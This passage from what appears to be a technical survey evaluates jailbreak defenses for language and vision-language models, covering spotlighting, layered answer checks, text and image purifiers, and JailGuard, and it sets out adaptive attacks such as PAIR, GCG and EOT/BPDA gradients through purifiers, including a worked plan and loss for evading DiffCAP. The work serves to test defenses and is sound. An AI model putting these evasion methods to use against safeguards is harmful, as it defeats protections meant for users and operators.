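For ten copies and $\epsilon = 0.05$, this requires $\alpha$ to be at least 89%. An exact binomial calculation shows that 70% is enough, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight. More importantly, the theorem doesn't establish what $\alpha$ is when someone attacks the defense. To connect $\alpha$ to the amount of damage $q$, they assume that $\alpha(q) \ge \alpha(0) + Lq$, where $L$ is a positive constant. This means that more damage reliably produces more refusals, which an attacker would try to prevent. They call $L$ a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change and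 can't guarantee that it rises.

### Checking the answer as well as the prompt

Bayoumi and colleagues' layered defense of November 2026 applies spotlighting to the user's whole message, telling the model to treat everything between the markers as data. It then adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations. The same model later reads only its answer in a fresh context and replaces it with a refusal if it finds the text harmful. The defense uses no random edits or voting.

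The evaluation compared fixed HarmBench prompts with a PAIR-based attacker that had ten attempts per request. The attacker, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, received the target model's replies but had no access to its weights or system prompt and no information about which defense was in use. The table shows attack success rates.

| Defense | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
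|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, there was no real difference between the reminder and spotlighting against the fixed prompts, but the attacker with ten attempts broke spotlighting almost twice as often as the reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that an attacker can persuade the model to stop treating a message as data, while a plain safety obligation is harder to argue against.

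Most of the attacker's extra success on Qwen came from repeated attempts. It still succeeded on 41 of 100 requests under the layered defense when it couldn't see the replies and learned only that each attempt had failed, compared with 48 when it could read them. A stronger attacker might make better use of the replies. This one was a small model with no knowledge of the defense, so 45.0% is a low estimate of a determined attacker's success rate.

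The check on the answer provided most of the improvement over spotlighting. On Qwen, attacks using the fixed prompts succeeded 18.3% of the time against the two prompt layers alone, and adding the check halved that rate. An attacker can argue against instructions in the prompt, but those arguments are not passed to the checking step. The check depends on the model recognizing harm in its own writing, which may be why the defense worked much better on Llama than on Qwen.

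To save effort, an earlier version applied its defenses only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier failed to flag 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. A tester who finds a classifier used this way should attack it first.

Bayoumi and colleagues also used one model to check answers and a separate classifier to score the experiment. SmoothLLM's published definition uses the same function $JB$ for both purposes. If the defense and the scorer share a judge, a harmful answer that the judge mislabels as harmless passes the defense and is also scored as a success for the defense.

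### The cost to ordinary users

The next table gives the highest attack success rate against each defense in the tests above, using results on Qwen for the layered defense and on Vicuna for the others. SmoothLLM's row is for the version that inserts characters, which did worst. Where there is an arrow, the value before it is for the undefended model and the value after it is for the defended one.

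| Defense | Most successful attack | Model calls per prompt | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | AutoDAN, adaptive: 90% → 78% | One per copy | Instructions followed: 46.8% → 23.6% |
| Paraphrasing | PAIR, adaptive: 76% → 70% | Two | Instructions followed: 46.8% → 29.8% |
| Semantic smoothing | AutoDAN-Turbo, replayed: 80% → 44% | Two per copy | Instructions followed: 38.1% → 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | AutoDAN-Turbo, replayed: 80% → 38% | Two per copy, plus a final answer | Instructions followed: 38.1% → 36.7% |
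| Layered defense | Ten attempts: 74.3% → 45.0% | One, plus a one-word check | Safe prompts refused: 9.6% → 19.6% |

The first two rows come from *Semantic Smoothing* and the next two from Lin and colleagues, who used a smaller Vicuna model. Systems that vote also need a judge for every copy, which may mean more model calls.

Running the copies in parallel removes much of the delay but doesn't reduce the computation. SmoothLLM took 4.2 seconds per prompt on Vicuna with ten copies and 3.7 seconds with two. Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing took 7.7 seconds with ten copies, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single run. Lin and colleagues consider this overhead insignificant, but it might matter to a company that pays for every token. With two copies, Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing took 1.6 seconds and still held the success rate of replayed GCG prompts to 1% or less, though that was the easiest attack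 to defend against in their tests.

The loss of usefulness depends on the task. With 5% swaps and ten copies, Llama 2's score on PIQA fell from 76.7% to 62.1%. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, so guessing would score 50%. Patches did less damage because they leave most words whole. A tester should include code, arithmetic and quotations among the ordinary prompts, because one wrong character can change the correct answer. Rewriting causes different errors, such as dropping a condition the user cared about.

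Robey and colleagues suggest a variant that answers the original prompt unless the vote judges it harmful, which removed the loss in their instruction-following test. As they describe it, the verdict is harmful only if every copy produces a harmful response. Taken literally, this would let an attack through whenever it failed on at least one copy. That doesn't fit their reported results, in which the variant cut PAIR's success on Vicuna from 82% to 43%, so anyone testing it should check what the code does.

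The layered defense's refusal figures come from XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer mistaken refusals. On Llama, the defense raised the rate of mistaken refusals from 8.0% to 25.6%, or 64 prompts. The check on the answer caused only 4 of those 64 refusals, so a version that changes the prompt less might keep most of the protection with fewer mistaken refusals.

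### Text purifiers

Other defenses purify text for classifiers, such as a model that sorts news stories by topic. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) copies the input several times, hides a random 30% of the words in each copy, and has a language model fill the gaps. The classifier labels each copy, and a vote decides the final label. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), which introduced the method that MaskPure builds on, reports that a single round of masking and refilling defends poorly.

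*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) works inside the classifier. It makes ten noisy copies of the encoder's numerical representation of the text. A small diffusion layer cleans each copy in five steps, and the classifier uses the average of the cleaned copies. The large encoder runs only once, so this takes much less computation than classifying ten rewritten texts.

Both groups tested their defenses against TextFooler, an attack that removes words one at a time to find which most affect the classifier's output, then replaces those with synonyms until the label changes. On a set of news stories, TextFooler cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 10.2%. An adversarially trained classifier had 54.7% accuracy under attack, and adding DiffuseDef raised this to 84.5%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 95%. MaskPure's accuracy under attack was up to 25 points higher than that of earlier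 defenses.

TextFooler wasn't designed for randomized defenses. It treats each score as exact, so noise can make it choose the wrong words or discard a useful synonym. An adaptive version would score each candidate over several random draws and keep those that work on most draws. This applies EOT's idea to a search over words. DiffuseDef also evaluated two attacks with white-box access. An attacker with that access could differentiate through DiffuseDef's five short cleaning steps, which is much easier than differentiating through DiffPure's 100.

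In June 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed wrote that no published adaptive attack had broken MaskPure or DiffuseDef. This still appears to be true in early December 2026, although an attack described in a paper on another subject would be easy to miss. Their search combined terms for diffusion with terms for attacks, so they could have missed a paper that called MaskPure a masking defense, unless they found it through a citation.

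The absence of a published attack is weak evidence that a defense is robust unless many people have tried to break it. Suppose a tester thinks there is an 80% chance that a defense is breakable, and a 10% chance that, if it is, someone would have broken it and published the result by now. Seeing no published attack should lower the 80% only to about 78%. The evidence would be much stronger if ten capable teams had tried and reported failure. Alotaibi and Ahmed call these defenses "unaudited in the sense that matters most" and recommend adaptive attacks on them as a research project.

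### Certificates over edits

MaskPure also comes with a certificate, which Gietz and Kalita base on earlier work by Zeng and colleagues. The basic argument for such certificates is that if the mask happens to hide every word the attacker changed, the attacked text and the original look identical from then on. Let $h$ be the probability of this, and let $p_A$ be the share of masked copies of the original that get the winning label. Under attack, that share can't fall below

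$$p_A - (1-h).$$

If this lower limit is above one half, the attacker can't change the label. But a mask that hides 30% of the words covers a changed word only 30% of the time, so the lower limit is at most 0.3 and this argument certifies nothing. Hiding 95% of the words would certify one changed word whenever $p_A$ exceeds 55%, if the classifier can still recognize the topic from the few words left. A practical certificate therefore needs a tighter argument, a mask that hides more words, or both.

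Even a strong certificate of this kind covers only texts within a stated number of edits of a given text. This is useful for a classifier, because the attacker usually wants to keep the original message, but a jailbreaker can write a completely new prompt. If a prompt already produces a harmful answer, a certificate that small edits won't change the outcome only shows that the jailbreak will still work after those edits. SmoothLLM's formula gives an even weaker guarantee, because it assumes that the attack fails after $k$ changes.

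Erase-and-check comes closer to a guarantee about harm. It deletes parts of the prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version and refuses if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker only adds a string of limited length to a forbidden request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The defense therefore catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches forbidden requests with nothing added. Attackers who rephrase the request get around this guarantee because no deletion recovers the original. Adaptive PAIR succeeded against erase-and-check on Vicuna 28% of the time in *Semantic Smoothing*'s test and 12% in Lin and colleagues' test. The defense also cut Vicuna's accuracy at following instructions by about half in both tests.

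## Evaluating image purification for vision-language models

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images, so a user can ask it to describe a photograph or read a sign. Several research groups have used diffusion purifiers to remove an attacker's changes from an image before the model processes it.

### How an image changes the answer

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) divides multimodal models into encoders, a fusion step and an output stage. The image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers. The fusion step combines these with the numbers that represent the words of the question, and the language model predicts its answer one token at a time. Changing the picture can therefore affect the answer much as adding words to the prompt would, although the new numbers need not correspond to real words.

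Suppose an attacker wants the answer to begin with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$. For an image $I$ and a question $q$, the loss is

$$L(I) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(y_j \mid I, q, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

The attacker scores each token as if the model had already produced the earlier ones, so a single run gives the whole loss. Every step from the pixels to this loss is differentiable, so PGD can adjust all the pixels at once. In text, the attacker has to replace whole tokens, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a replacement.

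*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) found that attacks on images succeeded more often than attacks on text. Two text attacks could change up to 30 tokens of a conversation with Vicuna, an aligned chat model, and the better one produced toxic output at most 8% of the time. PGD on images succeeded 100% of the time against MiniGPT-4, which is built on Vicuna, and against two other vision-language models. The size of the image changes was not limited, but the average $\ell_2$ distance from the original image was only 0.86 to 3.91.

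The text attacks failed to find prompts that existed. In a separate test on GPT-2, the researchers used brute force to find working prompts, then gave the better text attack the same number of tokens. It solved 11% of these cases. They conjectured that stronger text attacks would succeed, and GCG soon did. An image therefore makes the search easier, but text models may be just as vulnerable.

### DiffPure against jailbreaking images

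Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, searched for a single image that would jailbreak a model on many requests. They ran 5,000 steps of PGD to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce a set of 66 hateful sentences. The image also made the model comply with requests unrelated to those sentences. For requests about violence and crime, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.1% with an ordinary panda photograph to 80.0% with a version of it altered by up to 16/255.

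In a larger test, the researchers paired each image with 1,225 text openings chosen to elicit toxic continuations, and an automatic classifier scored the outputs. They then purified the attacked images with DiffPure at three noise levels. The table shows the share of toxic outputs, which was 34.8% with the unaltered photograph.

| Limit on the attack | No purification | Noise 0.25 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 |
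|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| None | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

Purification worked well on the unrestricted images, but at 16/255 two of the three noise levels left toxicity more than 13 points above the figure for the unaltered photograph. Qi and colleagues still concluded that all three noise levels purified the images effectively. Each row comes from a single adversarial image, so some of the unevenness may be due to chance.

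Noise left by the purifier may also have raised toxicity. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* that random noise alone raised MiniGPT-4's toxicity rate from 34.8% to 44.1%, and light purification of the noisy image left it at 44.3%. Attacked images gave rates of 44.5% to 45.5% after the same purification, whatever the attacker's budget. A tester should therefore also measure toxicity with a purified ordinary image, to separate the attack's effect from the purifier's.

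The text openings are unrelated to the panda, so a purifier could erase the whole picture and still do well on this test. Qi and colleagues also prepared all the images without accounting for DiffPure, and warned that an adaptive attack might defeat it.

### What differs from classification

An adversarial image for a classifier usually has to look unaltered, but a jailbreaker can upload any image. The unrestricted images in Qi and colleagues' test started as random noise, which a diffusion model is good at removing. An adaptive attacker could instead use broad shapes or smooth changes in color, similar to those in the low-frequency attack that broke DiffPure on classifiers.

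The target is also less specific. There are many ways to phrase a harmful answer, and the attacker often needs to control only its opening words, because the model tends to continue as it began. This gives the attacker more targets to try and makes success harder to score.

The attacker may also be able to change the text. Jain and colleagues write the attacked input as $\{X_1+\delta_1, \dots, X_n+\delta_n\}$, with a separate change and limit for each type of input. An image purifier does not change the text, so it cannot stop a jailbreak that works through wording alone. An image and a text that each fail separately may also succeed together.

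Finally, the harmful content may be visible in the image itself. An attacker can write a request on a sign or draw it as a diagram, and an accurate purifier should preserve both. DiffPure does damage writing, and on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, it cut LLaVA's accuracy on clean images from 37.1% to 20.9%. With DiffCAP, a newer purifier, accuracy was 28.3%. But a purifier that keeps ordinary writing more legible will probably keep an attacker's writing more legible too.

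### Four defenses and their tests

Wang and colleagues' DiffPure-VLM combines DiffPure with a model trained to tolerate noise. They compare it with *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a detector designed for both text and images. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiffCAP, which chooses the amount of noise separately for each image. *CoDefend* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses a purifier trained on pairs of attacked and clean images.

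| Defense | Models in the image tests | Limit on pixel changes | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure-VLM | InternVL2-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4-13B | 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 | None in the main experiments |
| JailGuard | MiniGPT-4 | Varies by attack | Main accuracy figure covers known attacks only |
| DiffCAP | OpenFlamingo-9B, LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4-13B, CLIP | 2/255 to 16/255 | BPDA and EOT at 8/255, on captions and questions |
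| CoDefend | BLIP, BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 | Not stated | None |

### DiffPure-VLM

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model's image encoder on safety examples and ordinary tasks, adding random noise to most of the images. The table shows toxicity at a budget of 32/255 with light purification (timestep 50).

| Model | Ordinary image | Attacked image | Attacked, then purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, original | 34.8% | 59.4% | 45.5% |
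| MiniGPT-4, fine-tuned | 16.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned | 43.6% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| InternVL2, fine-tuned | 29.9% | 70.6% | 33.4% |

On MiniGPT-4, fine-tuning or purification alone left toxicity above 45%, but combining them reduced it to 13.6%. Fine-tuning made the model less toxic with ordinary and noisy images, and purification lowered toxicity with attacked images to about the same level. Fine-tuning reduced general ability only slightly. For example, InternVL2's score on a broad test of image tasks fell from 59.9 to 56.2, not counting any effect of the purifier.

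Wang and colleagues argue that the purifier turns the attacker's changes into something like Gaussian noise, which the fine-tuned model can handle. Their evidence is that the differences between the purified and original pixels follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. But a histogram of these differences would stay the same if they were shuffled around the image, so it can't show that the attacker's pattern is gone.

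The attacker in these experiments optimized the image against the model alone. At timestep 50, with the usual noise schedule and pixel values from −1 to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17. A budget of 32/255 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.25 on that scale. An attacker who takes the purifier into account would therefore have a lot of room to make changes that survive purification.

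### JailGuard as a baseline

JailGuard makes several altered copies of the input, for example by rotating, blurring or masking the image, and compares the model's answers. It assumes that small alterations will break an attack on some copies but hardly affect ordinary questions. If $S_{i,k}$ is the similarity between answers $i$ and $k$, it turns each row of similarities into a distribution $Q_i$ that adds up to 1 and calculates

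$$D_{i,j} = \sum_k Q_i(k)\,\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}.$$

JailGuard flags the input if any divergence $D_{i,j}$ reaches a threshold, which is 0.025 for images on MiniGPT-4. Suppose two of three answers are identical and the third has a similarity of 0.5 to both. The largest divergence is then about 0.22, so JailGuard flags the input. If the similarity is 0.9 instead, the largest divergence is about 0.005 and the input passes. JailGuard also flags any input for which every answer is a refusal.

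An attack that works on every copy can produce similar harmful answers each time and pass as an ordinary question. An adaptive attacker would therefore use EOT to average gradients over the random alterations and aim for the same answer on every copy, which makes the attack both more reliable and harder to detect.

Zhang and colleagues report that JailGuard had a detection accuracy of 82.90% on images, tested with known attacks that had all succeeded against the undefended model. They caution that it may miss unfamiliar attacks and recommend tuning it for each model. Wang and colleagues compared JailGuard with DiffPure at 32/255. On a LLaVA model with ordinary safety training, JailGuard reduced toxicity from 70.4% to 52.1% and DiffPure to 51.1%, but with about 1,200 prompts, a one-point difference could easily be chance. The gap was larger on the noise-trained LLaVA, where toxicity was 48.9%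 with JailGuard and 43.9% with DiffPure. The attack in this comparison was not designed for either defense.

### DiffCAP's adaptive test

DiffCAP adds noise to an image in small steps. After each step, it uses CLIP's image encoder to compare the new version with the previous one, and it stops when their similarity reaches 0.96. A diffusion model then removes the noise. DiffCAP usually adds less noise than DiffPure, so it is faster and preserves more detail. An attack with a budget of 4/255 cut LLaVA's caption score on the COCO photographs from 115.5 to 3.1. DiffPure raised it to 105.0 and DiffCAP to 116.9.

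Fu and colleagues support DiffCAP's design with a theorem that enough noise restores the correct classification. The theorem relies on the randomized smoothing certificate, so it applies to the most likely label over many noisy copies of an image, but DiffCAP uses only one copy. The theorem also assumes that the classifier favors the correct label for the clean image at every noise level. No real classifier could meet this condition, because by the end of DiffCAP's noise schedule the original pixel values are scaled down to less than 1% of their size.

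The adaptive test is more informative. Fu and colleagues attacked 100 images per dataset at 8/255, using 50 steps of BPDA with the identity as DiffCAP's gradient. They also ran a version that averaged three random draws per step. The table shows some of the results with DiffCAP in place. Captions are scored on their similarity to human-written ones, and answers to questions on percentage accuracy.

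| Model and task | No attack | Attack ignores DiffCAP | BPDA | BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, COCO captions | 92.4 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 83.4 |
| OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 questions | 47.1 | 44.6 | 44.5 | 39.5 |
| LLaVA, COCO captions | 122.2 | 123.4 | 115.9 | 114.9 |
| LLaVA, VQAv2 questions | 69.9 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 66.9 |

This is the only adaptive test of a purifier among these experiments, and it is weak. It uses the identity gradient, which had made DiffPure look much more robust than it was on CIFAR-10. It also averages over only three draws per step, which is very few. Adding EOT made the attack less effective in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The differences were small and may be due to chance, but averaging should have helped if the gradients were useful.

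The attacker can also target the stopping rule, which the identity gradient doesn't account for. If CLIP produces similar embeddings for an image's noisy versions from the start, DiffCAP would stop adding noise early and remove less of the attack. Fu and colleagues set a minimum amount of noise for budgets above 4/255. A real defender doesn't know the attacker's budget, so the same minimum should apply in every test, including those on clean images.

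They also tested DiffCAP on jailbreaks, using Qi and colleagues' attack on MiniGPT-4 with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The model gave harmful answers to 16 of 40 requests with an ordinary image, 24 with an attacked image and 14 after purification. They describe no adaptive version of this test, so the caption results provide little evidence about whether DiffCAP stops an adaptive jailbreaker.

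### Does the cost of attacking DiffCAP make it robust?

Adaptive attacks on DiffCAP seem feasible based on the timings Fu and colleagues report, though they describe such attacks as having "prohibitively high time complexity" and argue that DiffCAP's changing number of steps makes it harder to attack. DiffCAP takes about 1.1 seconds to purify an image, so the 150 purifications in their strongest attack take less than three minutes per image. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step would need 4,000 purifications, or about 73 minutes. At $2 per GPU-hour, those purifications would cost roughly $2.50, not including the cost of running the language model.

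Computing exact gradients would take longer. If checkpointing takes four times as long as a plain purification, the same attack needs about five hours, or $10. The calculation should be easier than for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, which has 100 denoising steps, because DiffCAP usually needs about five or fewer with the step size and stopping times that Fu and colleagues report.

DiffCAP's speed helps defenders, but it also makes each step of an attack faster. Qi and colleagues' results show that one adversarial image can work for many requests, so an attacker could spend days on it and then share it online. The computation needed to attack many images may explain why the published test was so small.

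### CoDefend

CoDefend removes adversarial noise with a fine-tuned version of InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions. A language model then adds a protective phrase to the user's question. The evaluation used four existing attacks on image captions and questions. It did not test jailbreaks, although Zhu and colleagues include them in their threat model.

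Two of the attacks were designed to make the model describe a chosen target. CoDefend and ordinary DiffPure both reduced their success rates from between 74% and 100% to 0%, so these attacks were too easy to show which purifier is more robust. CoDefend did better than DiffPure on question answering. With BLIP-2 under one of these attacks, accuracy was 31% without a defense, 47% with DiffPure and 66% with CoDefend. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 32 questions. If so, CoDefend's lead over DiffPure was six correct answers.

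That CoDefend model was trained on examples of the same attack. Results on unfamiliar attacks were mixed. Against one of them, the purifier alone raised BLIP's accuracy from 50.4% to 58.8%, but adding the protective phrase returned it to 50.4%. The purifier did less damage to clean images than DiffPure. LLaVA's score for how well captions preserved their meaning fell from 95.1 to 91.1 with the purifier and to 79.5 with DiffPure.

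Zhu and colleagues did not test CoDefend against an attack designed to defeat it, so their results don't show how well it would resist one. An attacker with the weights could differentiate through the image editor or train a substitute for it.

### Purifiers around open-weight models

A purifier protects a model only if the person running the model uses it. Someone who wants harmful answers from an open-weight model can download the weights and leave the purifier out. Qi and colleagues made this point about DiffPure, and it applies equally to JailGuard, DiffCAP and CoDefend. Fine-tuning, as in DiffPure-VLM, changes the weights, but a jailbreaker can usually still get the original ones.

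A purifier can still help an honest user of an open-weight model. If a stranger puts an adversarial image on a web page that the user's AI agent will read, the user has good reason to keep the purifier on. A company that hosts the model can also force every image through it. But attackers can download the same model and prepare images on their own copy, so a test of either case should give the attacker the weights. The developer needs to state who runs the model, because the claim "protects LLaVA against jailbreaks" is false if the attacker runs LLaVA on their own computer and can remove the purifier.

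### A complete test of DiffCAP

Suppose a company hosts LLaVA-1.5 behind DiffCAP and claims the system resists jailbreaks. The attacker has the weights and the purifier's code, knows how the purifier draws its noise, and can submit any image and text. The tester needs separate results for attacks through the image, the text, and both together.

| Condition | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary photograph | Plain request |
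| Text attack | Ordinary photograph | Optimized |
| Image attack | Optimized through DiffCAP | Plain request |
| Written attack | Contains the request as writing or a drawing | Harmless question about the picture |
| Joint attack | Optimized through DiffCAP | Optimized |

Every image goes through DiffCAP, including the ordinary photograph. The joint attack should succeed at least as often as the text or image attack alone, because the attacker could start from either one and leave the other input unchanged. If it succeeds less often, the search has failed. If the text attack alone succeeds on most requests, the purifier can't make the system safe, however well it cleans images.

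For the joint attack, let $T$ be the text, $y$ the start of the harmful answer and $t_\theta$ DiffCAP with random noise $\theta$. The tester searches for an image and a text that minimize

$$(1-\lambda)\,E_\theta\left[-\log p(y \mid t_\theta(I), T)\right] - \lambda\,E_\theta\left[c_\theta(I)\right].$$

The first term is small when the model is likely to start the harmful answer. In the second term, $c_\theta(I)$ is the CLIP similarity between successive noisy versions of the image, so a high value makes DiffCAP stop early. *VLMShield* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted sum to combine an attack's original goal with evading the defense. The tester should try several values of $\lambda$, including zero.

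The search alternates between the two inputs. With the text fixed, PGD updates the image using exact gradients through the denoising steps, LLaVA's image encoder, and the image encoder in DiffCAP's stopping rule. For each noise draw, the attack runs the real stopping rule, then treats the number of steps as fixed when it computes the gradient. With the image fixed, GCG or an attacking language model proposes new wordings, and the tester scores each one on several freshly purified copies of the image. The averages should use enough draws that adding more doesn't improve the attack. A separate run with identity BPDA would show whether the exact gradient performs worse than a crude one.

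Gradient search alone could miss attacks that depend on what the image shows. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) describes attacks that revise an image and its text together after each reply from the model. Its own method first improves the attacker's written strategy, then trains the attacking model by reinforcement learning. A tester could run such an attacker against the defended system, starting from the best results of the gradient search.

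The tester can check the attack code on captioning, because a working attack that can change the image without limit must be able to make the caption wrong. This check doesn't work for jailbreaks, because there may be no purified image that makes the model comply with a given request.

After the search, the tester runs each image-text pair 100 times at the deployed product's temperature, with fresh purifier noise each time, and reports the success rate for one attempt and for 100. For some pairs, it is also worth purifying the image once and generating many answers from the result. If these answers vary as much as they do with fresh purification, most of the randomness comes from the language model. A judge that was not used in the search should decide which answers are harmful, and people should check its verdicts.

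The ordinary image tasks must use the same DiffCAP settings as the attacks. They should include captioning, answering questions about objects, and reading text and charts, with a separate score for each. On clean images, DiffCAP raised LLaVA's COCO caption score from 115.5 to 120.4, but lowered its accuracy on VQAv2 questions from 74.5% to 70.3% and on TextVQA from 37.1% to 28.3%. Averaging these scores would obscure the drop in reading accuracy. The tester should also ask the same questions with a blank image, because questions the model can answer without the picture can't show what purification removed.

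No study published in 2026, as of early December, seems to have run this whole test on a purifier for vision-language models. *VLMShield* comes closest, with adaptive attacks on both text and images, but its defense doesn't appear to be a purifier. The cost of the test is not prohibitive. At five GPU-hours per image, attacking 100 requests would take about 500 GPU-hours for the purifier, or $1,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Running LLaVA and searching for text would add to that cost.
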